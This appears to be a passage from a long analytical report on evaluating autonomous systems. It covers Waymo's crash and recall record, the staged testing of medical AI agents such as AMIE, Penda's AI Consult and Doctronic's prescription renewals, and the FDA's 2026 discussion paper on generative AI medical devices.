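The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes, and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Chance alone makes that 68% reduction uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost exactly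 what Waymo reports.

The IIHS reductions were 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though on few miles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, which may explain much of the difference. The IIHS analysis is independent but relies on crash reports and mileage from Waymo. Jang found that reports written by operators can affect conclusions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model that read the operators' written accounts recognised only seven of them.

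Driverless cars also often travel empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. In Jang's data, 52% of driverless crashes involved no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with an automated car injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only automated cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall rate, although fewer people can be hurt in a crash when a car is empty.

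Critics cited by Infobae object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly addresses this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in that study Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars make little difference to the result.

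Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive. According to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If excluding drunk drivers reduced serious crashes by the same share, human drivers would have had about 34 instead of 58, and Waymo, with three, would still have had about 91% fewer.

Other objections concern what the figures leave out. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also excludes freeways and includes almost no snow, so it is weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a wider range of conditions. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the Infobae article that such totals can work as publicity that plays down unusual failures. The school bus fault is an example,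 since it would not have changed any number in the table. Waymo is also the only operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so this evidence does not apply to its competitors.

### Which claims the mileage supports

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and neither chance nor any of these objections could plausibly explain the whole difference. The estimate for serious injuries rests on only three crashes, but even if Waymo had been lucky and its cars would normally have had nine, the reduction would be about 85%.

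The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, the same result is very unlikely to be luck.

Waymo's 271 million miles don't yet support a claim about deaths. The total is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure requires a record with no deaths. *Data*, a report by a Tucson news site, found one death in the federal reports on Waymo crashes from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate includes such deaths,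 so a fair comparison has to count this one.

With one death in 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have at most one death over that distance about a fifth of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a difference in deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. If there were no other deaths in the record, and none followed, the bound would fall below 1.09 at about 435 million miles, which the fleet would reach in spring 2027 at its current pace. A second death would raise that distance to about 580 million miles. These distances are rough, because 1.09 is a national rate from 2013 that includes freeways, and the right benchmark for Waymo's streets may be higher or lower.

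Waymo also cites simulations of its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars would prevent many deaths that people now cause. The simulations can't show whether the software would cause new kinds of fatal crashes, because every crash in the set began with a human mistake.

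Any death rate would also be an average over years of software releases, since Waymo pools them all. Injury crashes are common enough to check each new release separately. Over the roughly four million miles Waymo's cars drive each week, human drivers would have around 15 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars have two or three. A release as dangerous as human drivers would stand out within a week or two, and one that doubled Waymo's injury crash rate would probably show up in about a month.

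## Testing medical agents before and after they reach patients

Waymo can judge a new release within weeks because crashes are immediate and obvious. A medical agent's mistake may take months to show, and when a patient gets worse, the illness itself may be the cause. Developers therefore bring an agent closer to patients in stages, and each stage can reveal things the earlier ones can't.

| Stage | What testers can learn | What stays hidden |
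|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether the agent knows the medicine and keeps to basic safety rules, over thousands of cases | How it copes with people who leave things out |
| Past records | How it judges real patients from real, untidy data | What would have happened if somebody had followed its advice |
| Running silently beside clinicians | Whether it works on live data, and how often it disagrees with clinicians | How clinicians and patients would react to it |
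| Supervised use | Whether people can use it, and which mistakes a supervisor has to correct | Rare harms, and what happens when nobody is watching |
| Controlled trial | Whether care is better than it would be without the agent | Harms too rare for the size of the trial |
| Limited autonomy | How it does when nobody corrects it | Anything outside the short list of permitted tasks |
| Monitoring | Gradual decline, and harms that occur once in thousands of uses | Harms that nobody reports or connects with the agent |

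### Consultations with actors

Google trained AMIE, its diagnostic system, with simulated consultations in which language models played both the doctor and the patient, and another model criticised the doctor's performance. Google then tested AMIE the way medical schools test students, with actors who play patients from a script.

In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, actors worked through 159 scenarios. In each, they separately consulted AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, without knowing which was which. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate.

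The text-chat format favoured AMIE, since doctors rarely diagnose strangers by typing. Scripted patients also have consistent stories and illnesses chosen in advance. They are more like the simulated patients in AMIE's training than like real patients, so these studies could not measure the gap between simulated and real patients.

### Estimating a treatment's value from old records

Developers can also test an agent on past hospital records. This works well for diagnosis, because the agent's conclusion doesn't change which illness the patient had, and later tests often show what it was. It works badly for treatment, because a record shows only what followed the treatment the patient received.

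The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team divided about 17,000 intensive-care stays into four-hour blocks and sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states. The 25 possible actions combined five dose levels of each treatment. The learning algorithm earned 100 points when a patient survived and lost 100 when a patient died, and it worked out which action in each state led to the best average score.

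No hospital had used the resulting policy, so the team estimated its value by off-policy evaluation, which uses decisions made under one policy to estimate the results of another. It weights each patient much as importance sampling weights a staged driving test:

weight = product, over all the patient's decisions, of P(policy chooses this dose) / P(doctors choose this dose)

estimated score = sum of (weight × patient's score) / sum of weights

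Suppose a patient needed two decisions and the policy would have given a high dose both times. Doctors give similar patients a high dose 25% of the time at the first decision and 50% at the second. A patient who got the high dose twice has a weight of 4 × 2 = 8. A patient who got a low dose at either decision has a weight of zero, because the policy would not have given one.

By this measure the policy did better than the doctors, including in a second database of nearly 80,000 stays. Patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to those the policy recommended were also the least likely to die.

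Critics found the estimate unreliable, partly because few patients count towards it. If a stay involves ten decisions and doctors agree with the policy half the time, only one patient in 1,024 is treated as the policy recommends at every step, or about 17 of the 17,000. Omer Gottesman and colleagues, who studied sepsis policies of this kind in 2018, warned that such estimates can depend on a handful of records.

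The weights can also be very inaccurate, because researchers have to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each dose, and the errors multiply across decisions. If the true probability is 40% and the estimate is 50% each time, the weight is wrong by a factor of 1.25 after one decision and about nine after ten.

The most serious objection is that doctors act on things the records leave out, such as how a patient looks. Within one of the 750 states, sicker patients tend to get more drugs and also die more often, so the drugs can look harmful. The pattern in the death rates has a similar weakness. A policy of never treating anyone would match doctors' decisions most often in the mildest cases, and those patients mostly survive, so the policy could also seem to save lives.

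None of this proves that the AI Clinician's advice was bad. The estimate was just too weak to show that the advice was good.

An agent that runs silently on live data avoids one problem with old records, because it receives the same data clinicians have at the time, including late laboratory results and typing errors. But silent running still doesn't show what would have happened if the agent's decision had been followed. If the agent would have given two units of insulin and the nurse gave four, the patient's glucose reflects only the four units. An agent that interviews patients can't be run silently, because it has to ask its own questions.

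### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a doctor watched. Their clinician then received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

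The system in this study ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no extra medical training, whereas Google had trained an earlier version on simulated consultations. The team used simulated patients and advice from clinicians only to refine the system's instructions. The results therefore provide almost no evidence on whether training on simulated dialogues carries over to real patients.

A doctor followed every conversation by screen sharing and could stop it for any of four reasons, including a risk of clinical harm, but no doctor stopped one. From 100 conversations, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% would need stopping. That bound combines results from two models, because the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations to reduce delays. For either model alone, the bound is about 6%.

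The supervisors spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. These corrections were small, but a patient using AMIE at home would have had no supervisor to make them.

Three doctors later read each patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The final diagnosis was among the first three on the list for 73 patients and at the top for 55.

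For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, with no diagnostic test to confirm it. In most of these cases, the clinician had been sent AMIE's list before the appointment. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 patients than for the other 46. This would be expected if the list had influenced the diagnosis, but minor illnesses that need no tests may also be easier to identify.

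The same problem affects the comparison with clinicians. Doctors rated diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and the clinicians without knowing the source. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cheaper. However, many of the clinicians had read AMIE's transcript, so the study compared AMIE with clinicians who had its help. The clinicians could also examine the patient.

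The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy, mental health problems, people whose main language was not English and people who had only a phone to chat on. Two participants who had booked for something else had to leave when the conversation revealed that their real concern was pregnancy or mental health. An agent on general release would meet such patients every day, so it has to recognise when it is outside its operating domain.

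### A field comparison in Nairobi

The Boston study had no group of patients who went without AMIE. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) included a comparison group in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, which covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI.

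AI Consult reads the notes as the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to look at a red warning before continuing, but still makes every decision. Independent doctors then read a sample of the records and marked the errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Approximate share of visits with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% → 19% |
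| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% → 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% → 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% → 48% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points, and if that is 16% of the original rate, the original rate was about 35%. The tool clearly helped, but nearly half of the visits still contained what the doctors counted as a treatment error.

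The doctors judged only the written record, so some of the gain may come from more complete notes. A clinician warned about a missing detail may type in something they already knew, which improves the record without changing the patient's care. This is most likely for history-taking, where the reduction was largest.

Patients' own reports were less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could reflect a small benefit or chance. If the true difference is that small, a study would need about 24,000 answers in each group to detect it with 80% probability, more than this whole study could have supplied. Safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

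The researchers also had language models mark the records. GPT-4.1's marks showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% from the doctors' marks, and a 19% reduction in diagnostic errors, compared with 16%. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the model inside the tool, and it may favour notes written to satisfy a similar model. A study that relied on the automatic marks would have reported a larger benefit, especially for treatment.

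The benefit depended partly on factors that a benchmark would not measure. An earlier version of AI Consult gave good advice in an audit of 100 cases, but clinicians had to ask for it and used it in only about 60% of visits. Clinicians found it awkward to act on warnings that arrived after they had explained the plan to the patient, so Penda moved the warnings earlier. The effect grew after the company began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

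In 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its record system. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, helped by other quality work at the same time. But the trees could not cover the variety of problems that patients brought in, so Penda turned to a language model.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The agent closest to working without a clinician is probably Doctronic's, which renews prescriptions in Utah. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

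According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), Doctronic's AI agent may renew 190 common medicines for people with chronic conditions. It can't renew painkillers, ADHD drugs or injectables such as insulin. The agent checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the agent may handle that class alone. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the agent to the same standard as a doctor.

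All the published results come from the reviewed phase. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the figures for the first five months. The agent recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and referred the other 28. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 65 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other six or seven. They thought about nine of the 28 referrals were unnecessary.

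A 9% disagreement rate doesn't mean that 9% of renewals would have done harm, since missing a test result is often harmless. The 91% agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the doctors judged each case from the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor would not have known about it either. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study, and this kind of review is poorly suited to finding them. A better check would be for a nurse to phone a random sample of patients and ask the questions again.

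The threshold of 250 reviews is low for deciding to remove the doctor. Even if the reviews of one class of medicine found no serious error, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000 renewals. Doctronic also told regulators that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but the company did that review itself, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

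In April the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended. It argued that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation and that the agent is not allowed to change a treatment or start a new one. TechTarget also cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who says the contract is unclear about who is accountable for injuries. She warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after it has been accepted without going through the original scrutiny again.

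The argument in favour is that patients are also harmed when they run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment. Weighing the two risks requires knowing how many patients went without their medicine before and how many do now, and the reported results include neither number.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA, the national regulator, has not settled its own approach. It published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal authority for everything in it. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use some AI, but MedTech Dive quotes a government spokesperson saying that none of them uses generative AI, the kind that produces open-ended text or images.

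*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes an apparent exception. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the medical decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the agency doesn't count devices whose decisions come from fixed rules. If so, the design that has got furthest with the FDA is one in which the language model doesn't decide the treatment.

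The proposed risk framework has two scales. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the first, which covers what the software does, in four steps: it gives information, directs somebody towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The second is how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics lists some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient on how to adjust long-acting insulin is high risk even though the software only gives advice. Prescribing antibiotics without supervision for a confirmed throat infection is rated less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

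The FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. A conversation can also begin with general information and drift into instructions for the patient, so the FDA is considering how to treat whole conversations as well as single answers.

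The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence before release, modelled on how doctors qualify. Medical students can't be tested on every patient they might meet, so they take exams that sample their knowledge and then practise under supervision. For a device, the exam would be a set of benchmarks covering ten elements, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope, adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, giving consistent answers to reworded questions, and pausing for a human before an irreversible action. Refusing too often or sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure.

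The second part is clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five methods in order of rigour: running the device on past patients' data, running it silently, testing it with actors, having clinicians judge its handling of real cases, and a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study. The developer would have to test the finished product as patients will use it, not just the underlying model, because Bean and colleagues found that a model can do far worse when ordinary people use it than when it works alone.

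The comparison with doctors is weak in one respect, because an AI agent can pass an exam and then fail when the questions are reworded. A student who passes an exam on kidney disease can probably also handle a slightly different kidney patient, since people who have one ability tend to have related ones. The paper's robustness benchmarks test for such failures in AI agents, but only on the rewordings that somebody tries.

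### Comments and objections

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies general, human-like ability. It wants tests of defined tasks instead. The objection is fair, and the tests the Chamber asks for are similar to the FDA's ten elements.

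The Chamber also argues that the line between informing and directing is unclear. Two similar devices could face very different requirements, so companies might design products to avoid the stricter requirements instead of to address the risk. The Chamber asks for worked examples. It also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it, which the FDA is considering because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The Chamber replies that some patient tools only prepare people for an appointment, but the scale of consequences already accounts for that.

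Lenz raises a more basic problem. Testers need acceptance criteria to pass or fail a device, and those criteria come from its written requirements, but the paper does not discuss how to write requirements for software whose outputs vary. Law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA doesn't match specific risk levels to specific amounts of evidence or to its three existing device classes.

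In *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, Kallur describes a non-binding framework from October 2026 under which an agent should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it by performing well.

### Less certainty before release, more evidence after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for signs of decline. Innolitics strongly favours this change and would benefit from it commercially. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the software in one population, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company.

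Whether the trade is good depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a device gives 10,000 answers a day and clinicians review 100 of them. If a change in the underlying model raises the rate of minor errors from 1% to 5%, the reviewers will see about five a day instead of one, and notice within days. But if the device makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 answers, the reviewers will see one only about every 100 days, and by then around 100 patients will have received a dangerous answer.

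Reviewing mainly the high-risk answers would shorten the delay, and patients' complaints would reveal some errors sooner. Even so, the tradeoff looks reasonable for devices whose mistakes are mild or quickly reversible, but poor for those whose mistakes can kill. The FDA could use its own scale of consequences to distinguish between them.

Lenz points out that the agency has offered a similar trade before, in guidance on the benefits and risks of devices, but has been reluctant to use it. Others doubt that the monitoring would happen. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. MedTech Dive also reported that the device industry group AdvaMed, in comments on an earlier FDA request, opposed universal monitoring rules because they would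 duplicate existing ones.

The FDA also asks whether other AI agents could do some of the monitoring. Expert judges should be independent of the developer and the model's maker, and the agency says this would still apply when the judge is a language model. The marks GPT-4.1 gave in Nairobi suggest that human reviewers should also check a sample of the automatic judgements.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

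A predetermined change control plan lets a developer update a device without a new application. In the original application, the developer describes the planned changes, how it will test each one, and what result each must reach. For an insulin agent, a plan might permit retraining on new patients' data as long as a fixed set of test patients spends less than 4% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL. Extending the agent to children would fall outside that plan and require a new application.

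The FDA approved the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them, according to Covington. They suit software that changes in predictable ways. Generative devices are harder to plan for because changing the instructions, the documents the system consults or its safety filters can affect answers unrelated to the one the developer meant to change. Waymo's school bus fault was a similar side effect.

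The underlying model may also belong to another company, which can update it on its own schedule. The FDA therefore asks about contracts and technical controls that would let a device maker detect such updates. It also proposes voluntary "master files", in which a model's developer would confidentially give the agency details such as known weaknesses and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with permission, but would still have to prove that their product is safe. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to take part.

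After any update, the developer could repeat the benchmarks and compare the results with those from before release. This catches a general decline, but a small benchmark can miss rare errors. If an update adds an average of one severe error per 1,000 cases, a 1,000-case test has about a 37% chance of missing them all. Testers also need fresh cases each time, as they do when testing cars.

Lawmakers and advisers elsewhere are proposing similar measures. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that a UK commission recommends adopting change control plans. A draft US Senate bill would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Rolling review would shorten the wait for safety fixes, which would help when the version in use has a known fault.

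## Road failures after release, and how fixes are checked

Driverless cars get safety fixes quickly. Waymo owns every car it operates, and in November 2025 it updated the software on about 3,000 of them within 12 days, more than three weeks before it filed a recall. Over the next year it filed at least four more recalls, for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, entered flood water or moved off after a police officer told them to stop. Violations involving school buses and freeway lanes continued after Waymo announced fixes. Its cars still injure far fewer people than human drivers do. These cases show how well a company can find a violation, fix it and confirm that the fix worked.

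### Who can intervene

In the US, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and remedy it. For Waymo the remedy is usually a software update, and Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* notes that such a recall doesn't take the cars off the road. NHTSA can also open a preliminary evaluation when it suspects a defect, and a recall query when it doubts that a remedy worked. A company that fails to answer NHTSA's questions risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

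The NTSB investigates incidents and recommends changes. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has the most direct power because it issues Waymo's permit and can change it.

### School buses

NHTSA started its investigation on 17 October 2025 because a media report showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, past the extended crossing arm and near students who were getting off, and continued down the left side past the stop arm. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

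Meanwhile, Waymo's engineers had noticed that their cars were passing buses more often. In October they traced this to the feature that moves a car out of the way of priority vehicles. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The fix reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It stopped the software from ranking avoiding obstruction above staying stopped for a bus. The last citation that Waymo linked to the fault in its recall report to NHTSA dates from 14 November.

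Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo replied that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The district wanted the cars kept away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Its letter, quoted by Government Technology, described one car passing a bus while a student was still in the road. Some of the five incidents may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the rollout took until 17 November.

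NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, and there was no crash.

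On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars over school bus safety violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the date on which Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the fix failed. The total number of incidents is not public.

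Without that total, "most" doesn't show whether incidents became more or less frequent after the fix. The fault was on the road for about nine weeks before the fix, from mid-September to mid-November, and roughly 36 school weeks followed before the query opened. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 incidents. If 60 came after the fix, the rate fell from 4.4 to 1.7 per week, even though the fleet grew. If 90 came after the fix, the rate rose from 1.1 to 2.5 per week. School districts also began looking harder for violations after the news coverage, which would inflate the later count.

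Waymo could have fixed the defect covered by its recall and still have cars passing school buses. The recall concerns only cars that stop or slow for a bus and then move off, while NHTSA is investigating any pass made when the stop arm is out, or when the bus is preparing to load or has nearly finished. A car can also break the law because it never notices the lights or because a remote worker gives it a wrong answer, and the November update did not mainly address either problem. Austin documented 19 violations and Atlanta six, more than the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect. The difference suggests that some violations had other causes, although it may also reflect violations that never led to a citation.

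Neither Waymo's recall report nor the NTSB's account records a collision at a school bus. In a separate case in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school zone at drop-off time.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and its engineers expected roadworks to be difficult. Pierre Kreitmann, Waymo's software engineering director, said then that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

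Five months later, the cars began driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology:

- On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that it had not recognised, and on 19 April five more did. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes.
- On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
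- In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

The fix did not prevent further failures. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a later recall notice listing at least eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in effect narrowing the operating domain. Three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 cases.

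California acted two days after that. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. The agency noted that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions after May. It cited three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame, and another that tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic to clear debris. Officers blocked that car with their own, and it then stayed behind them, as Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes. (The DMV dates the Burlingame entry to 5 November, so it may be a different incident from the three entries on 9 November.)

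Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. On 19 November it filed a recall covering all of its cars, which numbered 4,488 according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo has no final remedy yet, and until it does, the cars stay off freeways unless a trained specialist is behind the wheel.

The accounts list no entries between 25 June and 1 October, but those 14 weeks were only weak evidence that the June update worked. The 13 entries in spring happened on only three dates, because every car runs the same software and several cars met the same closure. From the launch of freeway rides to the May restriction, that is about one date with entries every nine weeks. At that rate, 14 weeks without one would happen about a fifth of the time even if the update had changed nothing. Counting cars instead of closures would make the quiet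 period look like much stronger evidence than it was. The calculation is rough, partly because Waymo's report mentions other events without listing them.

### Flood water and police officers

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it away, and nobody was hurt. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when those roads were likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 cars, using that restriction as an interim remedy. NHTSA (2026) replied that the company still had to describe the final remedy. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the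 April restrictions were too loose.

Waymo filed the recall over manual traffic control on the same day as the one for closed lanes, after a single collision. On 8 May 2026 an officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The press accounts of the filing do not mention injuries. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

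Two weeks later another empty car crossed police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports that the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the intersection. It also includes Waymo's account that the tape had come loose and fallen in front of the car, which inched forward and stopped when an officer signalled. Either way, the car followed the officer's signal but failed to respond correctly to the tape, so the incident is not evidence that the hand-signal update failed.

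### Would a formal rule have prevented these failures?

Staying stopped for a bus is among the easiest safety requirements to state, and Waymo's cars had some version of it. Failures like these can happen because the rule is missing, because someone wrote or ranked it wrongly, or because the car misread the scene and so never applied the rule.

| Case | Did the car recognise the situation? | Apparent fault | Basis |
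|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes, it was yielding to the bus | Another goal overrode the rule | Waymo's recall report |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | It was unsure and asked a person | The person gave a wrong answer | The NTSB's preliminary account |
| Ramp closures, April 2026 | No | The rule never applied | Waymo's recall report |
| Closed lanes, May 2026 | Unclear | Misreading, wrong priorities or both | Waymo's recall report, which leaves this open |
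| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | The car slowed where it should have stopped | Inference, since the report gives no cause |
| Officer's signal, May 2026 | Yes, then it lost sight of the officer | The duty to wait lapsed too early | Inference from press accounts |

The autumn school bus fault is the best case for formal specification. The software had recognised the bus and was waiting for it, so a separate checker could have blocked the move with a rule such as "once stopped for a signalling bus, stay stopped until the signal is off". The checker would have had to rank this rule above keeping out of the way. Running the same rule over recorded drives would have flagged each violation without anyone watching a video. Waymo's remedy in effect changed the ranking, which a rulebook is supposed to make explicit before release.

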